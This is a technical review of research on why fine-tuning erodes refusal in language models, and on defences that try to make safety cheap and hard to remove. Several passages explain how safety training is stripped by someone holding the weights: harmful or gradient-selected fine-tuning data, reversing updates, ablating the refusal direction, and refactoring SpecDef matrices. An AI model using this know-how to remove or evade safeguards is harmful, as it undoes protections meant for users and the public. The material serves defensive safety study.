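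Deleting weights tests what refusal depends on now, while fine-tuning tests how a model can lose refusal later. In the freezing experiment, fine-tuning ended refusals even with the most important weights locked. Refusal could therefore rely on a small set of weights even if harmful training works mostly through other directions.

### What remains in dispute

Given these differences, the two papers don't directly contradict each other, but they still partly disagree. Wei and colleagues show that part of the refusal mechanism can be removed with a moderate loss of capability. They don't show that mathematics training leaves that part unchanged, or that harmful training has to change it. A safety subspace in the stronger sense, which Ponkshe and colleagues reject, would need both properties. Ponkshe and colleagues tested for one only in subspaces built from the largest changes.

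A natural next experiment would apply the second group's test to the first group's subspace. It would need a model with weights saved immediately before and after safety training, so that the difference between them doesn't include instruction tuning. Researchers would find the directions that matter for refusals but not for a broad set of ordinary tasks. They would then train one copy of the safe model on harmful answers and another on mathematics, remove the part of each update that lies in those directions, and measure refusal and capability again. As a baseline, they would repeat the removal with random subspaces that hold the same amount of each update's energy.

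If the subspace is specific to safety, removing it from the harmful update should restore refusal, and removing it from the mathematics update should leave the new skill intact. If safety and general learning share the subspace, removing it should weaken the effects of both updates. If harmful training bypasses the original refusal mechanism, removing the subspace should change neither effect much, and refusal would stay broken even though the weights that originally produced it were untouched.

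## Why does fine-tuning on harmless data weaken safety?

Fine-tuning on harmless data, with no intent to weaken safety, often weakens refusal and sometimes nearly destroys it. If refusal depends on a small part of a model's weights, an unrelated update should nearly always miss that part. A matrix of 4,096 by 4,096 weights has about 16.8 million entries, so an update to it is a vector in 16.8 million dimensions. If refusal were sensitive to ten of those dimensions, a random update would have on average about 0.00006% of its squared length in them. If refusal were instead sensitive to the 3% or so of weights whose deletion ends most refusals, that share would still be only about 3%. Real updates therefore can't be random with respect to safety, and researchers disagree about why.

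### What happens to fine-tuned models

*Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (2023), by Qi and colleagues, provided the early evidence, using Llama models and GPT-3.5 Turbo. As few as ten training examples could compromise a model's safety, according to the summary in *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026). Fine-tuning on widely used, harmless instruction datasets also weakened safety, though less than fine-tuning on harmful data did.

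Fine-tuning on harmless data also weakens safety in newer models, but how much depends on the dataset. Cao and colleagues trained seven chat models three times on each of five harmless datasets, using LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which freezes the original matrices and learns a small correction to each. Alpaca, a set of general instructions, raised compliance with harmful requests by at least ten percentage points in all 21 of its runs. Dolly, another instruction set, did so in 18 runs, and a set of coding instructions in 15. School mathematics and medical exam questions mostly changed compliance by only a few points. The exception was OLMo-2-13B, where mathematics raised it by 23 to 35 points. Compliance also varied between runs that differed only in their random seed, by a median of 5 points and by 26 in one case.

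The type of data doesn't determine how much safety is lost, even for a single model. Llama-3.1-8B still refused nearly all harmful requests after Cao and colleagues trained it on the mathematics dataset GSM8K, but *RefusalGuard* (2026) reports substantial damage to the same model's safety after LoRA training on the same dataset. The training settings probably explain much of the difference.

In *When Safety Routing Breaks*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned all the weights of two models on Alpaca examples. They also tested versions that first received extra refusal training on about 10,000 examples. The table shows MMLU scores and the share of harmful requests that got an unsafe answer.

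| Model | Unsafe answers: before | After 100 examples | After 5,000 | MMLU: before | After 100 examples | After 5,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 6.2% | 75.4% | 71.2% | 68.6 | 55.0 | 28.0 |
| Llama, extra refusal training | 0% | 59.6% | 67.6% | 63.1 | 47.2 | 27.6 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 7.3% | 63.6% | 57.9% | 74.3 | 69.7 | 50.6 |
| Qwen, extra refusal training | 0% | 67.5% | 57.6% | 73.7 | 68.7 | 48.5 |

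After 100 examples, Llama had lost nearly a third of its margin over the 25% that guessing would score on MMLU. Guo and colleagues describe the loss of capability as comparatively limited, which is fair for Qwen at that point but not for Llama. After 5,000 examples, Llama scored close to guessing, so this training was damaging the model in general.

Their LoRA results show a clearer separation between safety and capability. After fine-tuning on 100 examples, the original Llama model gave unsafe answers to only 2.4% of harmful requests. After 5,000, it did so for 44.8% and still scored 65.3 on MMLU. A model can therefore stop refusing many harmful requests while keeping most of its knowledge, but 100 examples aren't always enough to cause this.

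### Gradients that conflict

The most direct explanation is that learning the new task pushes the weights in a direction that is bad for safety. The gradient of a loss is the direction in weight space along which the loss rises fastest, and training moves the weights the opposite way. If a training step has size η, it changes the safety loss by approximately

−η (g_task · g_safe)

When the task and safety gradients have a negative inner product, a small step that lowers the task loss raises the safety loss. For example, if g_task = (1, 2) and g_safe = (3, −2), the inner product is −1. A gradient step on the task with η = 0.1 lowers the task loss by about 0.5 and raises the safety loss by about 0.1.

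*Understanding and Preserving Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) reports that safety gradients lie in a small subspace, that task gradients spread over a much larger one, and that the two are often negatively correlated. Some of the other evidence for conflict is weaker than it sounds. *Gradient Surgery for Safe LLM Fine-Tuning* (2025) found a persistently negative cosine between the two gradients, but a quarter of its training data was harmful. *NeuronGuard* (2026) found negative inner products in a large fraction of training steps, but two unrelated gradients would have a negative inner product about half the time, so we also need to know how large the conflicts are.

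Choosing the data by its gradients is a better test. He et al. fine-tuned a model on 100 harmless examples whose gradients resembled those of harmful examples and pointed away from those of safe ones. *Follow the Gradient* (2026) reports that attacks on the resulting model succeeded more than 70% of the time, compared with 13% after training on 100 random examples. Conflict between a dataset's gradients and those of safe examples clearly affects how much the dataset weakens safety.

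Guo and colleagues tested the reverse, using the examples with the least conflict. They ranked Alpaca examples by two published methods and trained three versions of Llama on the bottom 100. Between 53% and 71% of the models' answers were still unsafe. In five of the six comparisons, this share was lower than after training on random examples, and the largest drop was from 83% to 54%. They conclude that conflict makes the damage worse but isn't necessary for it.

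That conclusion is a little too strong. A low rank only means that an example conflicts with refusal less than others, and nearly every example in an instruction dataset trains the model to answer a request at once. If all of them conflict with refusal to some extent, no subset will be safe. The experiment therefore rules out a few bad examples as the sole cause, but not a conflict common to the whole dataset. Guo and colleagues' training was also harsh enough to damage Llama's general knowledge, and their random examples did far more harm than He and colleagues' did.

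A common conflict would also help explain why fine-tuning on instruction data usually weakens safety more than fine-tuning on mathematics, since "Write a guide to..." resembles a harmful request more than a word problem does. *Why LLM Safety Guardrails Collapse After Fine-tuning* (Hsiung, Pang and colleagues, 2026) links the damage to the similarity between the fine-tuning data and the data used for safety training.

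The common pull could also come from the model's earlier training. The "elasticity" account holds that a model tends to return to the behaviour it learned in pretraining, because pretraining used vastly more data than safety training. *A Gravitational Interpretation of Fine-Tuning Reversion* (2026) tested a related idea by defining a direction in activation space that points back towards behaviour from earlier training. The change in activations had a cosine of 0.43 with this direction after a single benign update, and 0.65 by step 20. The paper compares these figures with random vectors, which are too easy a baseline for real activations. More convincingly, blocking movement along the direction reduced harmfulness from 19.0% to 8.5% with little loss on the new task.

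### How a path can bend towards safety

In *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse*, Springer and colleagues argue instead that the first updates in fine-tuning may miss the directions safety depends on, but the training path can curve into them later.

They measure damage by how much the fine-tuned model's probability distribution over answers to safety prompts differs from the aligned model's. They calculate this difference as the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero only when the two distributions are identical. For the main results, they assume that the aligned model's answers are already ideal, but they relax this assumption in an appendix.

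The divergence is zero when training starts and can't be negative, so it has no slope at that point. For a small change Δ in the weights it is approximately

damage ≈ ½ ΔᵀFΔ

where F is the Fisher information matrix. To calculate F, one samples answers from the model, takes the gradient s of each answer's log-probability with respect to the weights, and averages the products ssᵀ. Along a unit direction v, the sensitivity vᵀFv is the average of (s·v)², so it is large if a small step along v changes the probabilities a lot. If the sensitivity is 100 along one direction and 0.01 along another, a step of 0.1 does damage of 0.5 along the first and 0.00005 along the second.

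The theory applies when three things are true, which together make up the "alignment instability condition":

- A few directions account for nearly all of safety's sensitivity. Call the subspace they span M.
- The first fine-tuning gradient is almost orthogonal to M.
- The curvature of the fine-tuning loss bends the path into M.

The third part is the new one. Treat training as smooth motion in which the weights always move at velocity −g, where g is now the gradient of the fine-tuning loss. As the weights move, g changes too. If H is the matrix of second derivatives of the loss, the acceleration is Hg, and after a time t the weights have moved by

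−t·g + (t²/2)·Hg + terms of order t³

Let P be the projection onto M. If g starts exactly orthogonal to M, then Pg = 0 and the first term contributes nothing inside M. The second still can. The condition requires PHg, weighted by sensitivity, to have a length of at least γ. (The weighting multiplies it by the square root of F.) For small t, the weighted distance travelled inside M is then at least about γt²/2, and the quadratic formula gives

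damage ≥ ½ (γt²/2)² = γ²t⁴/8

Doubling the training time therefore multiplies this lower bound by 16. If the gradient had overlapped with M from the start, the distance would have grown in proportion to t and the damage in proportion to t², so doubling the time would have multiplied the damage by 4.

A model with two weights, x and y, can show the bending. Suppose safety depends only on x, with damage ½x², and the fine-tuning loss is xy − y. At the starting point (0, 0), the loss has no slope along x, so the first step changes only y. Once y is above zero, lowering x reduces the loss, so training also pushes x down. After a short time t, y is about t and x is about −t²/2. Doubling t from 0.1 to 0.2 multiplies the damage by 16, from about 0.0000125 to about 0.0002.

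The published proof has a gap at the last step. The quadratic formula ignores an error that can be as large as t³, which is bigger than t⁴ for small t, so the bound doesn't follow without a further assumption. In the same example, suppose safety depends on x + y²/2 instead of x. The Fisher matrix at the starting point and the path are unchanged, but the changes in x and y²/2 now cancel, since −t²/2 + t²/2 = 0. The path still bends into M but does almost no damage, because the sensitive direction has rotated along with it. Springer and colleagues discuss rotation in an appendix, where they require the path to bend faster than the sensitive direction rotates, but their treatment keeps the same error term. The fourth-power law is best read as holding when the quadratic formula stays accurate along the path.

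### The tests on seven datasets

Springer and colleagues tested the theory on Qwen3-1.7B and Llama-3.2-3B. They fine-tuned each model on seven datasets, using both LoRA and full fine-tuning, and had another model rate the answers to 520 harmful requests on a scale from 1 (harmless) to 5. Before fine-tuning, Qwen scored 1.24 and Llama 1.11.

| Training data | Llama, full | Llama, LoRA | Qwen, full | Qwen, LoRA |
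|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dialogue summaries | 1.77 | 1.10 | 2.15 | 2.07 |
| Alpaca, 100 random examples | 1.76 | 1.31 | 2.92 | 2.68 |
| GSM8K, 100 random examples | 1.38 | 1.10 | 3.42 | 3.63 |
| Alpaca, 100 examples chosen by gradient | 3.70 | 1.18 | 3.68 | 3.15 |
| Risky financial advice | 3.82 | 4.71 | 3.78 | 3.94 |
| Bad medical advice | 3.65 | 2.46 | 3.86 | 3.92 |
| Openly harmful answers | 4.51 | 4.89 | 3.98 | 4.55 |

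The paper describes harmfulness as rising after every kind of fine-tuning, but Llama's score didn't rise after LoRA training on the summaries or the mathematics problems. Training on one hundred mathematics problems made Qwen nearly as harmful as training on bad medical advice did, but hardly affected Llama.

For each trained model, they then calculated an overlap score, ΔWᵀFΔW, where ΔW is the weight change written as one long vector. They first compressed the vectors with a random projection to make the calculation feasible. In full fine-tuning, the score generally separated the harmless datasets from the harmful and misleading ones. The exception was the gradient-selected Alpaca set, which did great damage but scored close to the harmless sets. Springer and colleagues suggest that noise from the compression or the variety of Alpaca's topics may explain this. Qwen's result on mathematics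 also seems hard to explain, because they report much lower overlap for the harmless datasets, yet training on mathematics raised Qwen's harmfulness to 3.42.

With LoRA, the score had no clear relationship with harmfulness. One proposed explanation is that LoRA introduces new dominant directions into the matrices, which makes the original Fisher matrix a poor predictor. Another is that LoRA strengthens the bending, which a score without curvature does not measure. Most people who customise open models use LoRA or something like it, so this failure limits the score's practical value.

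The experiments cover much less than the theory does. They support the first part of the condition, that sensitivity is concentrated, but less strongly than it might appear from the plots. Springer and colleagues estimated each Fisher matrix from 100 safe answers, and a sum of 100 products ssᵀ can't have more than 100 nonzero eigenvalues, however many weights the model has. The evidence for concentration is therefore the steep decline among those 100 eigenvalues.

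Springer and colleagues didn't measure whether the first gradient was orthogonal to M, how strongly the path curved, or how damage grew with time. The overlap score can't show any of these because it uses only the final weight change, so a curved path and a straight one with the same endpoints would get the same score. It also requires a finished training run, so it can't yet provide the advance warning they hope for. A second-order calculation could, but they say it currently takes too much computation.

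Other theoretical work derives the damage from overlap alone. For a least-squares loss, Awasthi, Gupta and colleagues prove a lower bound on how much fine-tuning on a few examples must change a model's other behaviour. The bound depends on the overlap between tangent spaces, which describe how small weight changes affect the model's outputs.

### Harm recognised but not refused

Conflict and curvature concern how the weights reach a region where safety fails, while the "safety routing" account of Guo and colleagues describes what has failed inside the model by then. In this account, pretraining teaches a model to represent harmful content, and safety training adds a route from that representation to a refusal. Benign fine-tuning then breaks the route but leaves the representation in place.

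Cao and colleagues' probe results fit this well. They placed each harmful request on a scale where 0 is the original model's average for harmless requests and 1 is its average for harmful ones. At the end of the user's text, the harmful requests that models with weakened refusal complied with had a median of 0.95, almost the same as those the models refused. At the last token before the answer, the median had fallen to 0.39 for the requests they complied with and 0.62 for those they refused, while harmless requests stayed at 0.

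Any fine-tuning changes activations at that last token, so Cao and colleagues used probes for request length as a control. These probes also lost some separation, but their decline tracked the loss of refusal much less closely. The researchers make no causal claim. It isn't surprising that harm recognition survives, since base models have it too.

To find where refusal failed, Guo and colleagues applied the model's output matrix to the activations at each layer, which gave a score for each possible next word. After benign fine-tuning, the scores of words that begin a refusal still rose in the later layers, but the scores of words that begin a compliant answer rose earlier and ended higher.

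Guo and colleagues also copied activations from the safe model into the fine-tuned one, at the position where the answer begins. Copying the final layer's activation restored 96.9% of the original preference for refusing, which they take as evidence that the final layer causes the change. But only normalisation and the output matrix come after that layer, so copying its activation nearly amounts to copying the safe model's output at that position, and would give a similar result for almost any difference between two models. Cao and colleagues found that the change begins much earlier, between 30% and 69% of the way through the layers.

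The Fisher results have a similar weakness. In the last layer's MLP output matrix, the maximum sensitivity rose by a factor of 11.2 for refusals after benign fine-tuning, compared with 1.2 for science questions. But Guo and colleagues calculated it from fixed refusal texts, and such gradients grow as refusals become less likely. For a choice between refusing and complying, the squared gradient is proportional to (1 − p)², where p is the probability of refusing, so a fall in p from 99% to 90% increases it a hundredfold. The rise could therefore be a result of weaker refusal rather than its cause. This wouldn't explain why sensitivity fell in the middle layers, so the location of the change is more informative than its size.

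The same effect may explain why Guo and colleagues' result appears to conflict with that of Springer and colleagues. Springer and colleagues describe safety as depending on sharply curved directions, but Guo and colleagues found that safety training made the model about 100 times less sensitive across most layers. This calculation would give that result for any model that refuses confidently.

The most practical evidence for the routing account is that a few safety examples can restore safe behaviour. After fine-tuning on 100 harmless examples, training on ten safety examples brought unsafe answers back to 0%. After fine-tuning on 5,000 harmless examples, 50 safety examples did so. *Safety at One Shot* reports that a single example fully restored safety in five models, even after harmful fine-tuning. It would be hard to relearn what counts as harmful from one example, so the models must have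 kept most of that knowledge. But refusing may be easy to teach even if none of the old route survives. One could test this by giving the same ten examples to a model that had never had safety training.

Guo and colleagues also started the models' answers with "I'm sorry". This reduced unsafe answers from 59.6% to 2.1% in the Llama model with the most refusal training, and from 85.7% to 34.9% in a Llama model with less. Any language model would naturally follow an apology with a refusal, so these results add little evidence.

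### Where the predictions differ

The three accounts can all be partly right, but they don't predict the same things.

| Question | Gradient conflict | Curvature | Routing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the first update already harm safety? | Yes | Hardly | No prediction |
| How does damage grow at first? | In proportion to time or its square, depending on the measure | As the fourth power of time | No prediction |
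| Does low-conflict data protect refusal? | Yes | Only briefly | Not reliably |
| Does the model still represent harm? | No prediction | No prediction | Yes |
| Can a few examples restore refusal? | No prediction | No prediction | Yes |

The results in the last two rows favour routing, although the other accounts don't rule them out. The first two rows distinguish conflict from curvature, and the limited evidence there favours conflict. The reversion experiment found a substantial shift towards earlier behaviour after one update, which is harder to explain if the path starts out nearly orthogonal, as the curvature account holds. However, that experiment measured activations, while Springer and colleagues' condition concerns weights.

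The speed of the damage suggests the same thing. In Cao and colleagues' runs that ended with weakened refusal, harmful compliance rose by a median of 22 points, 9 of them within the first 25 of 200 training steps. If damage grew as the fourth power of the number of steps throughout, only 1/4096 of it would have occurred by step 25, and if it grew as the square, only 1/64. Neither law describes the whole run. But the fourth-power law covers only an early phase, which might have ended before step 25, and the runs measured the rate of compliance rather than a divergence.

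Researchers could test this directly by saving the model after each of the first few dozen training steps and calculating the divergence on safety prompts. If they plotted divergence against steps on logarithmic axes, the slope would be near 2 if the gradient overlapped with the sensitive directions from the start, and near 4 if the training path had to bend to reach them. Developers could catch the first kind of damage by checking a dataset's gradients before training, but this check would miss the second.

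## Can safety cost no capability and still be hard to remove?

Developers can use null spaces by restricting safety training to changes that don't affect a model's ordinary work. Several methods now do this, with little or no reported loss of capability. If the null-space argument is right, this safety behaviour should also be easy to remove. Other researchers have worked on making safety behaviour hard to remove, even for an attacker who has the weights.

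### Keeping safety updates away from ordinary inputs

Niu and colleagues call their method null-space constrained policy optimisation (NSPO). They first run a model on 1,000 examples of common-sense questions, mathematics and coding, and record the inputs that each weight matrix W receives. If these inputs are the columns of a matrix K, the outputs are WK. After an update Δ, the outputs are (W + Δ)K, which equals WK if ΔK = 0.

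K has one column per token, so it is too large to use directly. NSPO instead uses KKᵀ, a smaller matrix whose eigenvectors are orthogonal input directions. Each eigenvalue is the sum of the sampled inputs' squared components along its eigenvector, so it is zero only if none of the inputs has a component in that direction. Exact zeros are rare, so NSPO treats eigenvalues below 0.0005 as zero. It collects their eigenvectors in a matrix Û and replaces the gradient G with GÛÛᵀ at each step of safety training.

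Suppose the sampled inputs are (3, 1, 0) and (2, 4, 0). Both lie in the plane of the first two axes, so the null space is the third axis. If safety training would add (5, 2, 4) to one row of W, the projection reduces this to (0, 0, 4). The original update would raise that row's output for (3, 1, 0) by 17. The projected update leaves that output unchanged but raises the output for a harmful prompt with the input (3, 1, 2) by 8. Later layers can use that increase to trigger a refusal.

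The safety training is reinforcement learning on about 11,000 examples, with rewards from a guard model that judges whether answers are safe. Niu and colleagues applied it to Llama-3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, and both gave fewer harmful answers on all seven safety benchmarks. On HarmBench, the share of harmful answers fell from 7.5% to 0.2% in Llama and from 13.8% to 0.5% in Qwen. On SORRY-Bench, which covers 44 categories of risk, the share roughly halved in both models, to 17% and 20%.

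The seven capability benchmarks covered knowledge, instruction following, mathematics and coding. Qwen lost at most 0.04 points on any of them. Llama lost 2.9 points on instruction following and less than a point on the others. W-DOOR, a rival method that combines refusal training with unlearning, made Qwen about as safe on several benchmarks but cut its GSM8K score from 81.7% to 57.9%.

Both models had received safety training before NSPO. The results therefore show that developers can strengthen refusal with little loss of capability, but not that all of a model's refusal behaviour would fit in such a null space.

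### What the guarantee covers

NSPO uses the null space of the sampled inputs, whereas the linear argument uses that of a capability readout. NSPO's guarantee is stronger in one way, because it still holds through normalisation and attention. If ΔK = 0 for every matrix that training changes, the first of them produces the same outputs as before on the sampled text. The next one then receives the same inputs, and so on to the end of the network. Capability is preserved because the update doesn't act on ordinary inputs, so later layers have no change to process.

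But the guarantee covers only the inputs in the sample. In the example, the update would change the output for an unsampled mathematics problem with the input (3, 1, 0.5) by 2. The guarantee is also approximate, because the directions that NSPO treats as empty can contain small components of ordinary inputs. And it applies to plain gradient steps, whereas optimisers such as Adam rescale each weight's step separately, which can push an update out of the null space.

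The size of the null space depends on these choices. An eigenvalue is a sum over all the sampled tokens, so adding samples can only raise it, leaving fewer directions below the threshold. When Niu and colleagues increased the sample from 500 to 2,000 examples, the models kept more capability but became less safe. Lowering the threshold had the same effect. Since protecting more ordinary text made safety training less effective, the directions useful for safety apparently overlap a little with ordinary inputs, although a smaller space might also just slow down learning.

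NSPO's guarantee for safety is weaker. Niu and colleagues prove that a small enough projected step won't make the safety objective worse, but the step may not improve it either. If the safety gradient is orthogonal to the null space, the projection removes all of it.

### A rerun with less improvement in safety

In *SafeSteer*, Li, An and colleagues (2026) ran NSPO on four models to compare it with their own method. The table shows average scores, which for the original NSPO study were calculated from its individual results. The capability averages cover seven benchmarks in the original study and five in *SafeSteer*.

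| Study and model | Harmful answers before | After NSPO | Capability before | After NSPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original, Llama-3-8B | 7.7% | 3.1% | 43.6 | 43.0 |
| Original, Qwen2.5-7B | 10.7% | 3.2% | 58.9 | 59.1 |
| Rerun, Llama-3-8B | 3.8% | 3.8% | 63.6 | 63.1 |
| Rerun, Qwen2.5-7B | 4.6% | 4.7% | 68.9 | 68.9 |
| Rerun, Llama-3.2-3B | 5.3% | 5.4% | 63.6 | 63.2 |
| Rerun, Qwen3-4B | 2.9% | 1.2% | 71.7 | 71.4 |

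Capability held up in the rerun, but only Qwen3-4B became safer. The two studies used different judges, and the starting models got much better safety scores in the rerun, so there was less to improve. That can't be the whole explanation, because Qwen2.5-7B still gave harmful answers to 19.3% of SORRY-Bench requests before NSPO and 19.6% after it. On the other six benchmarks, the judge was the same guard model that NSPO uses for its rewards, which should have favoured NSPO. But Li and colleagues were testing NSPO as a competing method, and may not have tuned it as carefully as its inventors did.

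The small loss of capability has therefore been easier to reproduce than the gain in safety. A small loss alone is little evidence that a method works, since a model that hardly changes will also keep its capability.

SafeSteer kept capability loss low without projecting updates into a null space. It trains a model to imitate a copy of itself with the refusal direction added, but applies the training signal to only 50 tokens typical of refusals. With 100 harmful prompts as training data, it reduced harmful answers in Qwen2.5-7B from 4.6% to 1.5%, while average capability rose slightly. In Llama-3-8B, harmful answers fell only from 3.8% to 3.5%.

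### Projecting gradients and activations

Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning*, protect average performance instead of the response to each input. They calculate the gradients of the loss on two small sets of reference data, one for helpfulness and one for truthfulness. If the columns of U are orthogonal unit vectors that span these gradients, the method replaces the safety gradient g with

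g − U(Uᵀg)

A small step at right angles to a loss's gradient barely changes that loss. The method removes only two directions from a space with billions of dimensions, so it leaves safety training almost unrestricted but also protects less. Sun and colleagues describe the guarantee as local and say it doesn't ensure that a model keeps all its capabilities.

On Qwen2.5-7B, supervised fine-tuning followed by direct preference optimisation lowered an instruction-following score from 64.3 to 51.9. With the projection, the score was 64.0, and the model resisted harmful requests about as well as without it. The MMLU score fell from 73.5 to 72.1 without the projection and slightly further, to 70.6, with it.

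The headline result is less informative because it averages relative changes, so low scores can have a large effect on it. Sun and colleagues report that the projection raised the average gain over ten benchmarks from 34.0% to 42.7%. About 7.5 points of that 8.8-point increase come from SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions, where the projection raised the model's accuracy from 0.5% to 3.0%.

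The directions that need protection also changed during training. When Sun and colleagues tested direct preference optimisation alone, accuracy on SimpleQA was 3.4% if they recalculated the reference gradients every five steps and 1.5% if they calculated them only once, which was no better than using no projection. This fits the earlier point that a capability readout doesn't stay fixed while a model trains.

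The same idea works on activations. Sheng, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *AlphaSteer*, leave the model's weights alone and add a correction to its activations:

h ← h + λTh

Sheng and colleagues choose the matrix T so that Th is close to zero for sampled harmless prompts and close to the refusal direction for harmful ones. The number λ sets the strength. To construct T, they treat a chosen percentage of the smallest eigenvalues as zero, so the size of the null space is a setting, not a discovery about the model. Averaged over seven types of attack, Qwen2.5-7B resisted 21% of jailbreak attempts without the method and 97% with it. They report that the models largely kept their usefulness on harmless tasks.

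*DNAlign* (Dang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) extends this to corrections recalculated for every new token. It protects the directions that hold most of the variation in activations on neutral prompts by removing each correction's component along them.

### Protecting refusal from later training

*A Guardrail for Safety Preservation* reverses the roles of safety and capability. It collects inputs from harmful prompts and restricts later fine-tuning to updates that have no effect on those inputs. While this constraint holds exactly, the model's responses to the sampled harmful prompts stay the same, however much it learns about a new task. This is true even if the training path curves towards safety, as Springer and colleagues describe.

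The paper tested this by fine-tuning Llama-2-7B-Chat on mathematics problems mixed with harmful examples. The table shows the percentage of answers to new malicious prompts that were unsafe after fine-tuning. Before fine-tuning, it was 4.4%.

| Harmful share of training data | Ordinary LoRA | With the guardrail |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 8.8% | 2.8% |
| 5% | 40.8% | 1.2% |
| 10% | 56.0% | 3.6% |
| 15% | 34.0% | 2.8% |
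| 20% | 60.0% | 2.4% |

Average accuracy on the mathematics test was 25.9% with the guardrail and 24.5% without it, so the guardrail didn't prevent the model from learning. At least for this task, useful training can avoid the inputs that trigger refusals. Ponkshe and colleagues' comparison of the largest weight changes couldn't have detected this kind of separation.

The method also freezes the parts of each matrix that contribute most on harmful prompts, but this did little by itself. When 10% of the fine-tuning data was harmful, unsafe answers rose to 52.0% without the projection, compared with 5.2% with the projection and standard LoRA initialization. Fine-tuning can work around frozen weights, as Wei and colleagues' freezing experiment suggested, but constraining the model's responses to harmful inputs also blocks that workaround.

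But the guardrail needs a large enough sample of harmful prompts. With only 120, it left 24.8% of answers unsafe, compared with about 4% to 5% with 220 or more.

### What happens when someone has the weights

These methods make different promises, and the main experiments tested them against different attacks.

| Method | What the projection protects | Attack in the tests | How someone with the weights could undo it |
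|---|---|---|---|
| Niu and colleagues | Responses to sampled ordinary inputs | Harmful prompts | Reverse the update |
| Sun and colleagues | Average loss on reference data | An optimised jailbreak | Reverse the update |
| Sheng and colleagues | Activations on sampled harmless prompts | Seven types of jailbreak | Leave out the added matrix |
| *A Guardrail for Safety Preservation* | Responses to sampled harmful prompts | Fine-tuning data that was up to 20% harmful | Fine-tune without the projection |

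None of these tests let an attacker edit or retrain the model freely, so they provide no evidence that the behaviour is hard to remove. The guardrail tests did include harmful training data, but only with the projection applied. A company that fine-tunes models on its customers' data could enforce the projection, but the publisher of an open model couldn't.

Removing AlphaSteer is easy, because setting λ to zero restores the original model. Since AlphaSteer has little effect on harmless prompts, removing it has little effect on them either. Reversing a weight update requires the earlier weights, which anyone could download for the models in these studies. If a developer published only the final weights, an attacker would have to find another way to remove the safety behaviour.

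For at least one method, directional ablation would be enough. Abu Shairah, Hammoud and colleagues (2025), in *Turning the Spell Around*, strengthen refusal by editing every matrix that writes to the residual stream. If s is the unit vector along the refusal direction, w is the average row of the matrix W, and c sets the strength, the edit is

W′ = W + c·swᵀ

In Yi-6B, this edit raised the refusal rate on harmful requests from 81.3% to 99.5%. It changed MMLU scores by at most 0.6 points in each of nine models, but it made the smallest Qwen model noticeably more likely to refuse harmless requests. The edit required only 50 pairs of harmful and harmless prompts and no training.

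Ablating s multiplies W′ by (I − ssᵀ). Since (I − ssᵀ)s = 0, the added term disappears:

(I − ssᵀ)(W + c·swᵀ) = (I − ssᵀ)W

The result is exactly what ablation would have produced without the edit. So however large c is, someone who ablates the same direction removes all the extra refusal and loses no more capability than they would have without the edit. The edit can still make the model much harder to jailbreak through prompts. In Qwen2.5-7B, it cut the success rate of one set of jailbreaks from 90.7% to 36.7%.

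One response is to train models so that their refusal survives ablation, as in the extended-refusal fine-tuning that Abu Shairah and colleagues cite. Spreading refusal over several directions could help it survive the removal of one, but an attacker can remove several too. Removing them needn't reduce capability much unless ordinary tasks also depend on them. Even if refusal survived ablation, fine-tuning might still remove it.

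### Tamper resistance and missing knowledge

Rosati, Zeng and colleagues (2026) tested defences against fine-tuning in *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety*. Much of their evidence concerns hazardous knowledge rather than refusal. They trained models on hazardous biology and counted the steps before accuracy on the biology part of WMDP passed 60%, compared with 25% for guessing.

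The table compares an undefended Llama-3.1-8B with three defences. ELM is an unlearning method meant to erase dangerous knowledge after pretraining. Tampering Attack Resistance (TAR) simulates fine-tuning attacks during training to make the model's safeguards more likely to withstand real ones. Data filtering removes dangerous material before pretraining begins.

| Defence | Accuracy at the start | Steps at learning rate 10⁻⁶ | At 5 × 10⁻⁶ | At 10⁻⁵ | At 3 × 10⁻⁵ |
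|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 48% | 93 | 30 | 20 | 10 |
| ELM | 20% | 120 | 33 | 23 | 20 |
| TAR | 29% | Not reached in 510 | 126 | 66 | 66 |
| Data filtering | 41% | Not tested | Not tested | Not reached in 510 | 126 |

A test at a single learning rate can greatly exaggerate how durable a defence is. With TAR, accuracy is only 31% after 510 steps at the lowest learning rate, but an attacker who uses five times that rate needs only 126 steps to overcome the defence.

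Data filtering resisted attack longest at the two learning rates where the tests allow a comparison. At 10⁻⁵, the filtered model reached only 48% after 510 steps, while the model with TAR passed 60% after 66 steps. The comparison isn't exact, because filtering requires a separately pretrained model, and that model's unfiltered counterpart hardly learned below 10⁻⁵. Filtering may last longer because the attacker has to teach the model something it never learned, instead of restoring access to knowledge it still has.

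Filtering removes knowledge that a vaccine researcher might need as much as an attacker does. It can't replace refusal, either. Planning a bank robbery, for example, requires mostly general knowledge, and removing that from the training data would ruin the model. Filtering also can't stop a model from using dangerous information that someone puts in the prompt. This test measured only hazardous knowledge, so it doesn't show how much TAR reduces ordinary capability.

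### Slowing the attacker's training

Rosati and colleagues also propose a defence called SpecDef, which makes a model hard to fine-tune without changing its answers. It multiplies the largest singular values of a weight matrix by a large number and inserts another matrix that cancels the change.

Suppose a model multiplies its input by a single weight of 2. SpecDef might replace this with a weight of 2,000 followed by a weight of 0.001, which gives the same output. A small change to the second weight has 2,000 times as much effect as the same change to the original weight. For a squared-error loss, the curvature along the second weight is therefore 2,000², or four million, times the curvature along the original. Gradient descent becomes unstable unless the learning rate is small compared with the inverse of the curvature, and at such a low rate, weights elsewhere in the model barely move.

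Training the unlearned Llama model on biology failed at every learning rate tested with a multiplier of 10,000 in five layers. Within ten steps, perplexity had more than doubled and accuracy on WMDP was still about 20%. Before this training, even a multiplier of a billion changed standard benchmark scores by no more than one point.

If the multiplier is too small, SpecDef can help the attacker, because larger gradients speed up learning as long as they don't make it unstable. When Rosati and colleagues trained Llama on harmful answers at the lowest learning rate, an undefended model took 293 steps to pass the harmfulness target. With a multiplier of 1,000, training ended after an average of 33 steps, and the average harmfulness score was above the target. Perplexity had doubled in at least one of the three runs, but in the others the defence apparently made the attack faster.

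An attacker who understands the defence can also reverse it. The simplest way, which Rosati and colleagues acknowledge, is to multiply the two matrices back together. They also prove that, even if a developer hides the cancelling matrix, the attacker can split each matrix into k matrices whose largest singular values are at most M^(1/k), where M is the largest singular value in the defended model. If M is one billion and k is 4, this limit is about 178, which is low enough for training to work again.

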